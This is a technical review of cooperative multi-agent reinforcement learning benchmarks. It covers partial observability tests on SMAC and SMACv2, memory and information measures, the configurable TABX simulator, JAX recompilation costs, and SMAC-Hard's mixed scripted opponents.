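Q_tot can be predicted accurately without observations even when an agent needs them to choose well. Q_tot estimates the reward still to come, which the time step predicts fairly well if most battles unfold in a similar way. Two actions can differ in value by less than the prediction error, so a small error doesn't guarantee that the better action can be identified. On corridor, the time step alone predicts Q_tot to within about 8 per cent, yet open-loop play, which ignores observations, fails.

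Hiding only some features is more informative. On 2c_vs_64zg, hiding everything about the allied units raises the error only from 1.8 to 1.9 per cent, while hiding just the enemies' health raises it to 5.5 per cent. QMIX's values on that map depend on how much damage the Zerglings have taken and hardly at all on the state of the other Colossus.

### What random starts fix

Because SMACv2 randomises units and starting positions, agents cannot know in advance which units they will control or where those units will start. Ellis and colleagues trained an open-loop version of MAPPO on SMACv2 for ten million steps, and it did not learn a good policy on any map, even those where normal MAPPO and QMIX won often. The prediction test gave a similar result. Hiding everything added at least 12 percentage points to the error on the SMACv2 maps they tested, compared with at most about 7 on the SMAC maps.

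These results are good evidence that agents have to observe the battlefield to do well on SMACv2. They do not show that agents also need memory or information that only a teammate has, because an agent's own current observation might be enough.

Ellis and colleagues call the harder case *meaningful partial observability*. It requires one agent to observe something relevant to another agent's present or future choice, which the second agent does not know and cannot infer from its own observation. An enemy that every agent can see, or that none can see, therefore does not qualify.

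By this definition, SMAC hides little important information from its agents. Agents can see further than they can shoot, and the two armies start close together, so a unit can walk forward and attack whatever it sees. Its own observation contains much of what it needs to know. Random starting positions alone do not change this.

### Measuring memory and coordination separately

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, developed a set of measures for these different needs. The simplest is the memory–reactive gap,

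Δ = J(recurrent) − J(feed-forward),

where J is the average return in test episodes. Unlike a recurrent policy, a feed-forward policy has no memory and acts on the current observation alone. Each pair of runs uses the same algorithm, scenario and seed.

A one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test then checks whether the gap is reliably above zero. The test ranks the paired differences by size and compares the ranks of those that favour memory with the ranks of the rest. If memory made no difference, ten pairs would all favour it only once in 1,024 experiments. A small advantage can still pass the test if it is consistent across pairs.

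The other measures use conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), which is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows Z. Suppose an agent that sees a particular observation goes left half the time and right half the time, so there is one bit of uncertainty about its action. The agent's history carries one bit of information about the action if it determines which way the agent goes, and none if it makes no difference.

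In the formulas below, oⁱ is agent i's current observation, uⁱ its current action, and hⁱ its history before the current step. T is the episode length.

| Measure | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| History–action relevance | I(hⁱ; uⁱ \| oⁱ) | Does an agent's past help predict its action, once we know what it sees now? |
| Private information flow | I(hⁱ, oⁱ; uʲ \| hʲ, oʲ) | Does what agent i knows help predict agent j's action, beyond what j itself knows? |
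| Action coupling | I(uⁱ; uʲ \| oⁱ, oʲ) | Do two agents' simultaneous actions go together more than their current observations explain? |
| Directed information | (1/T) Σₜ I(hⁱ; uʲ \| hʲ) | Does agent i's past help predict what j does next, beyond j's own past? |

Tessera and colleagues divide each measure by the uncertainty that remains in the action to get a share between 0 and 1. They also compute observation–action relevance, I(oⁱ; uⁱ), which is high when an agent mostly reacts to what it currently sees.

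In Speaker–Listener, one of the MPE movement tasks, the speaker sees which landmark is the goal but cannot move, so it sends messages to a listener that can move and has no other way to learn about the goal. The speaker's past therefore helps predict the listener's next move, and directed information, which measures this dependence, exceeds 0.15. In Simple Reference, another MPE task, goal information is available at every step through a wider channel, and directed information stays low.

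### An audit of 37 scenarios

Tessera and colleagues applied the measures to 37 scenarios in seven groups. They trained IPPO and MAPPO, each with and without memory, using ten seeds and tuning the settings for each scenario. They did not train MAPPO on the first version of Overcooked, where every agent sees the full state and a centralised critic would add nothing. Unlike researchers in many SMAC studies, they gave each agent its own network weights.

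Estimates of mutual information from limited data can be above zero even when no relationship exists. Tessera and colleagues therefore shuffled each agent's actions within each episode and recomputed the measures. They counted a property as present if the original value exceeded the average shuffled value for any agent under any of the training methods. For memory, they required both history–action relevance above the shuffled value and a significant gap in return.

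The table gives the number of scenarios that met each criterion. MaBrax divides a simulated robot's body among several agents, and Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own.

| Group | Scenarios | Memory helps | Private information flow | Action coupling | Directed information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, SMAC-style maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
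| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked, version 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked, version 2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| All | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

Memory helped in 16 of the 37 scenarios, or 43 per cent. It helped in all 15 MPE and SMAX scenarios but in only one of the other 22. The overall percentage therefore depends heavily on how many scenarios each group contributes, much as an average win rate depends on which maps are included.

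Private information flow appeared in 67 per cent of the SMAC-style maps and the same percentage of the SMACv2-style maps. Tessera and colleagues suggest that the redesign, which was intended to increase the need for teammates' information, may not have done so. The comparison is weak, however, because there are only three SMACv2-style maps, and a different result on one would change their percentage by 33 points.

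The share of kitchens that qualify rises from 20 per cent in the first version of Overcooked to 82 per cent in version 2. Version 2 hides information from teammates by design, so Tessera and colleagues take the rise as confirmation that the measure works. Part of the rise may come from the counting rule, because a version 2 kitchen could qualify under any of four training methods, but a version 1 kitchen under only two. However, the values themselves also tend to be higher in the six kitchens new to version 2, where each kitchen's highest value is between 0.10 and 0.12, compared with 0.03 to 0.08 in version 1.

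The criteria are also easy to meet. All five version 1 kitchens count as having action coupling, with values of only 0.01 or 0.02.

### A difficulty with the information measures

A more basic problem with private information flow is that its true value is zero for any team of decentralised agents that don't share a source of randomness. Each agent chooses its action using only its own history and observation, so once both are known exactly, information about a teammate can't improve the prediction of that action. The true history–action relevance of a feed-forward policy is also zero, because the policy has no access to its history.

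Yet the published estimates are often well above zero. On MaBrax's ant robot, history–action relevance is 0.46 for feed-forward IPPO and 0.02 for recurrent IPPO, although only the recurrent policy has memory.

The likely cause is that the estimator cannot hold a continuous observation exactly fixed, so it compares moments when the observations are similar. If an agent's action depends on its exact joint angles, its past angles or a neighbouring agent's angles help to estimate the exact current ones, and so appear to add information. Shuffling the actions does not correct for this, because it also breaks the link between an agent's actions and its own observations.

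Directed information avoids this objection because it does not hold agent j's current observation fixed. A teammate's earlier actions can change what j sees now, and so what j does. The memory–reactive gap also avoids it, because it compares returns directly. Those returns are the best evidence in the audit. The counts for private information flow need more caution, because a high value may show that two agents' observations overlap, which is nearly the opposite of private information.

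### Why memory can help where open-loop play succeeds

Ellis and colleagues found that agents can win on many SMAC maps without observing anything. Tessera and colleagues found that memory helps on every SMAX map they tried, including the nine based on SMAC. The contrast is sharpest on 2s3z and 3s5z. Open-loop MAPPO matched normal MAPPO on the SMAC versions of those maps, but on the SMAX versions memory helped more than on any of the other seven SMAC-based maps, with median differences in return of 1.24 and 1.17.

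The two results are compatible because the experiments compare different kinds of agent. An open-loop policy receives the current timestep but no observations. A feed-forward policy receives the timestep only if the game includes it in the observations, so identical observations at steps 5 and 20 produce the same action probabilities. A recurrent policy can count steps or remember which part of a manoeuvre it has finished. Memory could therefore raise returns by helping agents replay a fixed sequence of actions, even on a map with no hidden enemies to track.

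The experiments also used different simulators. Rutherford and colleagues gave SMAX an enemy script that is harder to exploit than SMAC's, so an action sequence that wins on SMAC's 2s3z may lose on the SMAX version.

Finally, a memoryless policy may win often and still be worse than one with memory. A researcher could test how much each of these explanations contributes by training open-loop, feed-forward and recurrent agents on the same SMAX maps and giving some of the feed-forward agents the time step as an input.

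### Conventions that look like reasoning

*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, offers an explanation of how teams can score well without using hidden information. It argues that agents trained together often settle on conventions, which are arbitrary habits that work because every teammate has learned them too. For example, drivers who all keep to the left do not have to work out what each oncoming driver intends.

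The Prediction Game, a scenario for four agents, was meant to require them to model one another. At every step, each agent chooses an action and predicts what the others will choose. The team's reward depends on how many predictions are right. Each agent can see the previous actions of its two neighbours.

Some of the agents were blind. They received no observations, no time step and no record of their own past actions. They still scored almost as well as the others:

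| Teammates | Recurrent | Feed-forward | Blind recurrent | Blind feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agents they trained with | 9.97 | 9.59 | 8.94 | 9.23 |
| Two replaced by fixed agents | 4.80 | 4.04 | 4.57 | 4.62 |

Blind agents can do this because they control what they have to predict. If every agent keeps to a habitual action, its teammates can learn the habit during training and don't need to see the action. When the experimenters replaced two teammates with agents following a fixed script, the habits no longer matched and every score fell by about half. On average, the agents that could see did no better than the blind ones.

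The same kinds of network could learn to use observations when the task required it. In another experiment, two learning agents trained from the start alongside two scripted partners. Each partner cycled through a series of actions, repeating each one for several steps, and began every episode at a random point in its cycle, so the agents could not rely on a convention to fix the starting point in advance. Recurrent agents learned to follow the cycles, feed-forward agents did worse, and blind agents failed. In the 2025 paper, Tessera and colleagues conclude that the benchmark's design, rather than limits in the networks, caused the earlier shortcut.

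A high score does not show that agents can model their teammates, because the blind agents earned their reward by following a convention. That is a good solution if the same team will always work together. The Prediction Game is also unusually open to conventions because an agent can choose any action without penalty, whereas a Stalker that always moves left will probably die.

Some evidence comes from less artificial tasks. On several MaBrax robots, blind agents earned non-trivial returns, even without the time step that Ellis and colleagues had given their open-loop agents. In Hanabi, agents used their observations, but feed-forward agents scored nearly as well as recurrent ones. The observations included the whole discard pile, so agents had less to remember than if they had seen only its top card.

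### What trained agents can show about a task

All these tests examine particular trained policies, but whether a scenario requires an ability depends on every possible policy. A task requires memory if the best policy with memory beats the best policy without it. The memory–reactive gap compares only two policies that a particular algorithm found. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that stronger or weaker algorithms may give different results on the same scenario.

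In version 1 of Overcooked, every agent sees the full state, so the gap between recurrent and feed-forward agents should be about zero. In the kitchen called Asymmetric Advantages, however, the median gap was −220, meaning that the recurrent agents earned 220 less. Since a recurrent network can in principle ignore its memory, the shortfall must come from training. The gap therefore combines the benefit of memory with the performance lost in learning to use it, and a task where memory is useful could show no gap if these effects cancel out.

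Hanabi may be such a case. Tessera and colleagues suggest that IPPO and MAPPO failed to make good use of memory there, which does not mean that memory is useless in Hanabi.

The information measures also vary between studies. In the 2025 paper, the information that observations carried about actions was 69 per cent of its maximum in Hanabi, compared with 22 per cent in a SMACv2-style map. In the 2026 paper, observation–action relevance was between 0.10 and 0.14 in Hanabi, compared with roughly 0.3 for IPPO on a five-unit SMACv2-style map. The papers scale the measure differently, but that difference alone would make the 2026 Hanabi figure higher than the 2025 one.

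A more direct check is to change what agents observe and see whether they do worse. Tessera and colleagues added random noise to the observations in two MPE tasks. Returns fell more in Simple Spread than in Simple Reference, and feed-forward IPPO's actions had also depended more on its observations in Simple Spread. This gives the measure some support, but only from two tasks, and the result still describes the trained agents more than the tasks.

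Adjustable scenarios need the same checks. *TABX* includes a scenario called clover, "intended to demonstrate the necessity of global information". The enemies start out of sight or behind bushes, and the learning team has ranged units that can scout the bushes from a distance. These choices are sensible, but agents might still win without global information by learning where the enemies usually are, or by shooting into the same bush at the same moment in every battle.

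A researcher can check whether clover requires the ability it is meant to test by training open-loop and feed-forward agents on it alongside the normal agents. The result would apply only to that configuration, because moving a bush or randomising the enemies' positions could change what agents need to win. In an experiment on sight range, for example, the open-loop agents should be trained at every range tested. If they win as often as the normal agents at every range, a difference between two algorithms is poor evidence about how well either copes with limited sight.

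## How configurable environments work

In some configurable environments, the experimenter chooses a fixed value for each setting for the whole experiment. Others draw new values at random before each battle. SMACv2 mostly uses random draws, while TABX allows both.

### Random battles in SMACv2

SMACv2 draws each unit's type from fixed probabilities, which are the same in training and testing. StarCraft II does not allow units of different races on one team, so each scenario uses a single race and three of its unit types. If the two teams are the same size, they get the same units. If the enemy team is larger, its extra units are drawn from the same probabilities. Each race has five scenarios: 5, 10 or 20 units on each side, 10 against 11, and 20 against 23.

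Starting positions also vary. In "reflect" battles, the learning team's units start at random points on one side of the map and the enemies start at the mirror-image points. In "surround" battles, the learning team starts in the centre with enemies along the four diagonals.

SMACv2 also changes the units' sight and attack ranges. SMAC gives every unit the same ranges, so a melee unit such as a Zealot can choose to attack a distant enemy, and the game then moves it close enough to strike. SMACv2 uses each unit's true ranges from StarCraft II but sets a minimum attack range of 2, because Ellis and colleagues found that the true ranges made attacking too difficult for melee units.

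A small piece of code, the Distribution class, controls how SMACv2 draws teams and positions. A researcher who wants a different mix can write a new Distribution without changing the rest of the environment.

Drawing a condition at random stops agents from memorising one battle, but it does not show the condition's effect. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a Medivac, which heals other units, helps MAPPO more than QMIX. In the Terran mix that MUTE's experiments use, each unit has a 10 per cent chance of being a Medivac. About 59 per cent of five-unit teams therefore have no Medivac, 33 per cent have one, and 8 per cent have two or more. The win rate combines all of these battles.

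The researcher could sort the test battles by number of Medivacs, but the agents would have practised mostly without one. In five-against-five battles, the enemy also has a Medivac whenever the learning team does. A controlled experiment would train some teams with no Medivac and others with exactly one, all against the same enemy. The unit probabilities are part of θ, so measuring the effect of a Medivac requires changing θ.

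A researcher can also keep the distribution of units and starting positions fixed while changing another setting. The extended partial observability challenge, the harder version of SMACv2, lets researchers set a probability p that controls which agents can see an enemy. When one agent first sees an enemy, a random draw for each teammate determines, with probability p, whether that teammate can see the same enemy for the rest of the battle. At p = 1, every teammate can see the enemy once it is in range, and at p = 0, only the first agent can. Units and starting positions still vary from battle to battle, but their distribution is the same at both values of p, so a comparison between the two values is controlled.

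### What a TABX configuration contains

TABX, a battle simulator presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, makes many more conditions adjustable. It receives a configuration whenever a battle resets, with four groups of settings:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Units | health, starting position, speed, attack damage, attack range |
| Terrain zones | type, position, size, strength of the effect |
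| Opponent rules | how often scripted units act at random, how close an enemy may come before ranged units retreat |
| Physics | length of a time step, how strongly units bounce off each other |

Researchers can write these settings in a file or use a graphical editor, where they place units and zones on a map and type in the attributes.

There are nine predefined units: four melee, three ranged and two that heal. These are the default numbers for six of them:

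| Unit | Health | Speed | Damage per hit | Attack range | Wait between attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 60 | 1.1 | 14 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Assassin | 70 | 1.4 | 22 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Mammoth | 685 | 1.2 | 20 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| Archer | 40 | 1.0 | 28 | 27.0 | 8.0 |
| Cannon | 100 | 0.5 | 80 | 40.0 | 10.0 |
| Healer | 25 | 1.0 | −7 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

The Healer's negative damage restores an ally's health. The other three units are TheKing (a strong melee fighter), Deadeye (another ranged unit), and Paladin (a sturdier healer). A scenario can override any of the defaults. For example, the ambush scenario raises TheKing's health from 346 to 800.

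Some of the predefined scenarios store units and terrain separately, so a researcher can put the same armies on different terrain. The names of these scenarios list their units and terrain features. For example, in 2F1M2Avs2S1K_2L2B2S, two Farmers, a Mammoth and two Archers face two Assassins and TheKing on a map with two lava zones, two bushes and two swamps. The name does not give positions, so two scenarios with the same letters and numbers can have different layouts.

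### Sight, attacks and terrain

A TABX unit sees a fan-shaped area in front of it, so agents have to turn to find enemies. An agent has seven actions: four moves, two turns, and an attack (or a heal, for healing units). The paper's appendix also lists an idle action. The moves follow the map's directions whichever way the unit faces, so an Archer can back away while still facing its pursuer.

In SMAC, an agent chooses which enemy to attack. In TABX, an attack hits the nearest enemy inside a rectangle in front of the unit, and the rectangle's length is the unit's attack range. If a Mammoth steps between an Archer and the Healer it is facing, the arrow hits the Mammoth. Healing works the same way on allies.

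This also removes information that the open-loop agents had in SMAC, where the list of permitted actions shows when an enemy is in range. TABX forbids an attack only while the unit is waiting to attack again, so its list does not show whether an enemy is in range.

In each step, the simulator first moves the units and resolves collisions, then carries out the agents' actions, and finally applies the terrain's effects and checks whether the battle is over. Heavy units push light ones aside. Dead units still take part in collisions, so they can block a path. A unit that tries to leave the arena loses 10 per cent of its maximum health per unit of time, and the simulator puts it back inside.

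Terrain zones are ellipses of three types:

- **Lava** takes health from any unit inside it at every time step. The zone's strength sets the amount.
- **Swamp** multiplies a unit's maximum speed by a number no greater than 1. At 0.5, an Assassin slows from 1.4 to 0.7.
- **Bush** hides a unit from opponents unless they are in the same bush. Teammates can still see it. Attacking, or being attacked, reveals the unit to the other team for a while.

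### How TABX rewards a team

All agents on a team receive the same reward at each step:

rₜ = Δ[(1/|A|) Σᵢ hᵢ/hᵢᵐᵃˣ − (1/|E|) Σⱼ hⱼ/hⱼᵐᵃˣ].

A is the set of allied units, E is the set of enemies, h is a unit's current health and hᵐᵃˣ is its maximum health. The expression in brackets is the allies' average share of health minus the enemies', and Δ is the change since the previous step. If an Archer hits one of three Assassins, that Assassin loses 28 of its 70 health points, or 40 per cent, and the team receives a reward of 0.4/3, or about 0.13.

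When the battle ends, the team receives a further +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. If both teams start at full health, the undiscounted step-by-step rewards add up to the difference in health between the teams at the end. A team that kills every enemy and keeps 40 per cent of its health on average therefore receives 0.4 + 1 = 1.4.

If time runs out, the team with the higher average share of health wins. A tie counts as a loss for the learning team, so its agents cannot win by avoiding the fight altogether. They could still gain a small lead and then run away, which would not work in SMAC, where every timeout is a defeat.

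### When one setting changes several conditions

Changing a single number in a TABX configuration can change more than one thing about the battle. The clearest case is the scripted units' behaviour, which depends on their attributes:

| Role | Attribute that gives the role | What the script does |
|---|---|---|
| Assassin | speed, with a threshold of 1.4 | targets the visible enemy with the lowest maximum health and tries to get behind it |
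| Ranger | attack range, with a threshold of 10 | keeps its distance and looks for bushes when it has no target |
| Healer | negative attack damage | follows the nearest injured ally |

A unit can have several roles at once. Suppose a researcher raises the speed of the enemy Farmers from 1.1 to 1.4 to see how algorithms cope with faster opponents. The new speed passes the threshold for the Assassin role, so the Farmers also start attacking from behind. If MAPPO then loses its lead over IPPO, the cause could be the speed or the new tactics. *TABX* lists the role thresholds among the opponent settings, so the researcher could also raise the speed threshold to keep the old tactics.

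A unit's health affects the reward as well as how long the unit survives. If an Assassin has 140 health instead of 70, the same arrow removes 20 per cent of its health instead of 40, and the archer's team gets half the reward for the hit. A difference between algorithms could then come from the tougher enemy or from the weaker training signal.

Experiments on sight have a similar problem. The unit attributes in *TABX* include a sight angle but no sight distance, so a researcher would have to vary the angle or add bushes to change how much agents see. But the field of view also limits the width of the attack rectangle, so narrowing an agent's sight may also make its attacks harder to land.

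### One battle with an added bush

Suppose two Farmers, controlled by trained agents, face one scripted Archer that starts out of their sight. A researcher runs the battle from the same starting positions with and without a bush near the Archer. The bush can change the battle in these ways:

1. At reset, an unused zone slot in the configuration becomes a bush. All the other settings stay the same.
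2. Each Farmer's first observation now includes the bush's type, relative position, size and strength. The agents may act differently from the first step, before the bush has hidden anyone.
3. The Archer cannot see a target. Without the bush, it would turn on the spot to search. With the bush, its Ranger rules send it into the bush first, and it searches from there.
4. One Farmer turns towards the Archer. In the open, the Farmer would observe the Archer's position, health and remaining wait before the next shot. With the Archer in the bush, those entries are all zero, just as if the Archer were behind the Farmer. The full state available to a centralised critic during training would still include the Archer.
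5. The Archer sees the Farmer, turns and shoots. The Farmer's health falls from 60 to 32, and the team's reward for the hit is −(28/60)/2, or about −0.23. The shot also reveals the Archer for a while.
6. If a Farmer reaches the bush and enters it, the two units can see each other. Three hits of 14 damage are enough to kill the Archer.

If the Farmers win less often with the bush, the bush caused the drop, but concealment may not be the only reason. The Archer also moved to a different place, and the agents received a different observation from the start. The researcher could replace the Archer with an enemy that does not seek out bushes, so that the enemy's route differs less between the two versions. Another useful control would be a swamp with a speed multiplier of 1, which the agents would observe but which would have no effect. Either test would require many battles because the scripted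 units sometimes act at random.

### Why JAX programs need recompiling

TABX and SMAX both use JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical code to run on graphics processors. JAX helps mainly by letting one processor run thousands of battles at once. Rutherford and colleagues measured about 83 steps per second for a single battle on SMAC's 2s3z. The SMAX version ran 540 steps per second for one battle and 2.7 million for 10,000 battles in parallel.

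Compilation takes time, and some changes to a scenario make JAX compile again. Google's tutorial *Control JAX compilation with jax.jit* explains that when a program first calls a function marked for compilation, JAX runs it with placeholders that have a shape and a number type but no values. JAX records the operations, compiles them and stores the result. Later calls can reuse the compiled version if their inputs have the same shapes and types.

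In one of the tutorial's examples, a program calls a function on arrays of length 100, 200, 100, 200 and 300. JAX compiles three times, once for each new length. Compilation takes tens of milliseconds for a tiny function and can take several seconds for a training step of a large neural network.

In a battle simulator, five units with ten attributes each might form a 5 × 10 array. Raising a Farmer's health from 60 to 80 changes only a value in the array, so JAX can reuse the compiled program. Adding a sixth unit makes the array 6 × 10, so JAX has to compile again.

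According to JAX's documentation, changing an input's value also causes recompilation if the input is "static", meaning that the programmer has built its value into the program as a constant. A simulator that stores its unit types or map this way has to recompile for each new scenario, even if the number of units stays the same.

The simulator avoids the problem with shapes by padding its arrays to fit the largest battle it will need. A mask, which is a list of ones and zeros, marks which places are in use. Google's example pads the numbers 1, 2 and 3 with thirteen zeros to make an array of length 16. An ordinary average over that array is 6/16, or 0.375. The masked average divides by the three real entries instead and gives 2.

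TABX pads its battles with disabled units, which make no decisions and do not count in the reward. If they did count, a team of three padded to six would get only half the proper reward for changes in its own health. TABX also keeps space in each observation for unused terrain zones. Padding requires the simulator to fix the maximum number of units in advance and may add unnecessary calculations for the unused slots.

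The set of available actions matters for the same reason. A SMAX agent has a separate shooting action for each enemy, so adding an enemy adds an action. A TABX agent has one attack action however many enemies there are.

Rules need similar treatment. An ordinary "if" statement fails in a compiled function when it depends on an input value, because that value is not available while JAX compiles the function. The programmer can instead write code that computes both outcomes and selects one. A zone's type can then be a number in the configuration, so changing lava to swamp does not require a new program.

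### TABX and SMAX speed tests

*TABX* includes two speed comparisons with SMAX. The first runs both simulators through 100 randomly generated scenarios and includes the time SMAX spends recompiling for each one. According to the *TABX* project page, TABX was faster in every configuration tested, and its advantage grew with the number of parallel battles.

The second comparison uses one scenario and excludes compilation time. With small teams, TABX was as fast as SMAX or faster. With larger teams, SMAX was faster when few battles ran in parallel, but the gap shrank as more battles ran in parallel. TABX does more work per step because it calculates fields of view, attack rectangles and terrain effects. Its advantage in the first test therefore comes from avoiding recompilation.

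How much this helps depends on how often an experiment changes the scenario. If compilation takes C seconds and the simulator then runs v steps per second, n steps on one scenario take C + n/v seconds. For example, training MAPPO for 20 million steps on TABX's clover scenario takes about eight minutes, so an extra ten seconds of compilation would add only 2 per cent. But if the scenario changed after every battle, compiling could take up most of the time.

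Recompilation therefore adds little time to an experiment with five fixed settings. It matters much more in unsupervised environment design (UED), where the training method keeps choosing new configurations.

The short training time of each run is probably more important for controlled comparisons. On clover, 20 million steps take about five minutes with IPPO and about 29 with QMIX. Testing MAPPO and IPPO at five sight angles with five seeds each would take 50 runs, or about five and a half hours one after another on the same graphics processor. The main clover experiments in *TABX* use 100 million steps, which would raise the total to about 27 hours. A single run in the original SMAC experiments could take more than half that long, though on older hardware and a different task.

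### Other configurable environments

Other environments offer fewer settings or different ones:

| Environment | What a researcher can change | How |
|---|---|---|
| SMACv2 | probabilities of units and positions, chance of seeing a teammate's enemy | code |
| SMAX | units and scenarios | code |
| JaxNav | layout of the area that robots cross | code |
| Overcooked Generalisation Challenge | kitchen layout | layout descriptions |
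| TokenEnv | layout and each agent's task | four ready-made layouts, with tasks assigned each episode |
| MARL-BattleGrounds | map, units, team sizes, reward used in training | program options |
| TABX | units, terrain, opponent rules, physics | file or graphical editor |

SMAX has simpler rules than StarCraft II. It has no Medivacs, Colossi or Banelings, so researchers cannot use it to test how algorithms use healing units. In its surround battles, unlike SMACv2's, either team may start in the middle, which ensures that a 50 per cent win rate is always achievable.

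JaxNav and the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge both vary the layout of the task. *TABX* criticises this kind of environment for offering a narrow range of options, especially for terrain. That criticism is fair for studies of unit strength or opponent behaviour. But a study of how kitchen layout affects cooperation may need only a small set of layout options, and the narrower range leaves fewer other settings to keep track of.

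TokenEnv, from *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is a configurable environment without combat. Agents on a grid have to stand on buttons to open doors for each other. At the start of each episode, every agent gets a task it could not know in advance, which involves reaching tokens. Every agent can see the whole grid, so TokenEnv is suited to studying changes in the task rather than limited sight.

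*MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a JAX simulator in which two teams of one to five agents fight. It has 52 maps and five classes of unit with different abilities, such as a Priest that heals and a Hunter that traps enemies. Researchers can change the map or the units without recompiling, because the arrays keep the same shapes. The game is competitive, but it becomes a cooperative task for the learning team when the opponent is scripted. A game that runs out of time is a draw, so a team cannot win by taking the lead and then hiding.

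*TABX* and *MARL-BattleGrounds* each include a table comparing their own simulator with others on criteria their authors chose. In the *TABX* table, TABX is the only multi-agent environment with a full mark for configurable settings. *MARL-BattleGrounds* compares 17 environments on 22 features and gives its own environment full marks on all of them. It also states that none of the other JAX or GPU-based simulators in its table has class abilities such as healing. TABX has healing units, but it is not in that table. These comparisons are useful for finding out what each environment offers, but they are weak evidence about which is best for a particular experiment.

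Fixing conditions can also make a task too predictable. In MARL-BattleGrounds, the same actions from the same starting state always lead to the same result, and the scripted opponents are also deterministic. If a researcher fixes the map, units and starting positions against one of these opponents, a fixed list of actions can be optimal, by the earlier argument about open-loop policies. To test whether agents respond to what they see, the researcher would need to keep something random, for example by drawing maps at random from the same set at every setting.

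## Scripted opponents and what beating them shows

In most cooperative benchmarks, the enemy is a heuristic opponent, which follows hand-written rules and does not learn. A win rate therefore measures how well a team has adapted to one script, not whether it would beat a different opponent on the same map.

### A weakness in SMAC's default script

SMAC's enemy script is a single order in the map file that sends every enemy unit to attack towards the learning team's starting point. On the way, the units attack agents they see, and they keep switching targets during the fight. Deng, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *SMAC-Hard* that enemies who meet nobody on the way can get stuck at the starting point, so a team can hide at first and then kill them one at a time. They report that many trained teams win this way on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. A difference between two algorithms on that map may therefore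 partly reflect which one found the trick more often.

They also tested the effect of adding a second enemy script on 10m_vs_11m. One script attacked the nearest Marine and the other attacked the weakest. QMIX and MAPPO each trained for two million steps with five seeds, and both won all or nearly all battles against either script alone. When the enemy used one of the two scripts at random, QMIX won 36.9 per cent of battles and MAPPO won 39.4 per cent.

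If the enemy's script is to shoot the nearest Marine, an injured Marine should fall back so that a healthier teammate takes the fire, but if the script is to shoot the weakest, the injured Marine should go forward as a decoy while the others attack. Against the mixture, the agents have to work out which script they are facing by watching which Marine the enemy shoots.

That difficulty doesn't fully explain the low scores. A team that always played the right response to the first script would win nearly all its battles against that script, so it would win about half its battles overall even if it lost all the others. Both algorithms can learn that response, yet both scored below 40 per cent against the mixture. At least part of the drop therefore comes from the difficulty of training against two scripts at once.

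### How SMAC-Hard mixes its scripts

SMAC-Hard replaces the default order with scripts that language models helped write. One model plans strategies for both sides, others turn the plans into Python decision trees, and another reviews the simulated battles and suggests changes. The environment picks one of a map's scripts at random, with equal probabilities unless the researcher changes them. A learned policy can also control the enemy team.

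Deng and colleagues trained five algorithms on 23 maps: QMIX, QPLEX, MAPPO, LDSA (a value-based method that assigns agents to subtasks) and HAPPO (a relative of MAPPO whose agents need not share weights). The table gives win rates in per cent for QMIX and then MAPPO, and the last row gives averages calculated from the individual maps.

| Map | Default script, 2 million steps | Mixed scripts, 2 million steps | Mixed scripts, 10 million steps |
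|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 97.3 / 94.1 | 34.4 / 70.4 | 41.3 / 87.4 |
| MMM | 98.2 / 92.6 | 81.7 / 25.0 | 98.8 / 32.7 |
| 2s_vs_1sc | 99.2 / 100 | 1.7 / 56.0 | 75.6 / 83.8 |
| Average of 23 maps | 78.4 / 76.2 | 38.4 / 41.8 | 57.9 / 56.6 |

Against the default script, the two algorithms are within six points of each other on all three maps because both win nearly every battle, which hides their differences. Against the mixed scripts, MAPPO leads by 36 points on 2s3z and QMIX leads by 57 on MMM, and both gaps widen when training continues to ten million steps. On 2s_vs_1sc, MAPPO's lead shrinks from 54 points to 8 with longer training, so QMIX was mainly slower to learn there.

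Most of this does not show up in the averages over all 23 maps. QMIX leads by two points against the default script, MAPPO leads by three against the mixed scripts, and QMIX leads by one after longer training. These averages do not show that either algorithm generally copes better with varied opponents.

The mixed scripts may also be stronger than the default one. On 2m_vs_1z, the default Zealot turns on whichever Marine is attacking it, so two Marines can take turns distracting it. In SMAC-Hard, the Zealot keeps chasing the same Marine, so that Marine has to keep running while the other shoots. All five algorithms scored zero there, even after ten million steps. Training against each SMAC-Hard script separately, as in the 10m_vs_11m experiment, would show how much of the drop comes from stronger tactics and how much from not knowing which script is in use.

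### Meeting the scripts for the first time

In another test, QMIX, QPLEX, MAPPO and HAPPO trained for ten million steps against SMAC's default script and then faced the mixed scripts without further training. They won no battles in 60 of the 92 combinations of algorithm and map. On 12 of the 23 maps, including MMM, 25m and corridor, none of the four algorithms won a battle.

A win rate of zero could mean that the scripts were unfamiliar or that they were too strong for any of these algorithms. QMIX's results from the two kinds of training help distinguish between these explanations. All win rates below are against the mixed scripts, after ten million training steps.

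| Map | Trained against the default script | Trained against the mixed scripts |
|---|---|---|
| MMM | 0 | 98.8 |
| 25m | 0 | 78.1 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 0 | 68.1 |
| 3s_vs_4z | 74.6 | 79.4 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 53.1 | 34.4 |
| 2m_vs_1z | 0 | 0 |

On the first three maps, QMIX can beat the mixed scripts if it trains against them, so the scripts' strength does not explain the zeros. On 2m_vs_1z, QMIX fails whether or not it has trained against the mixed scripts, so the test cannot show the effect of unfamiliarity. On 3s_vs_5z, teams that had never faced the mixed scripts did better than teams that had trained against them. Kiting probably works against all these scripts, and it may be easier to learn against the default one.

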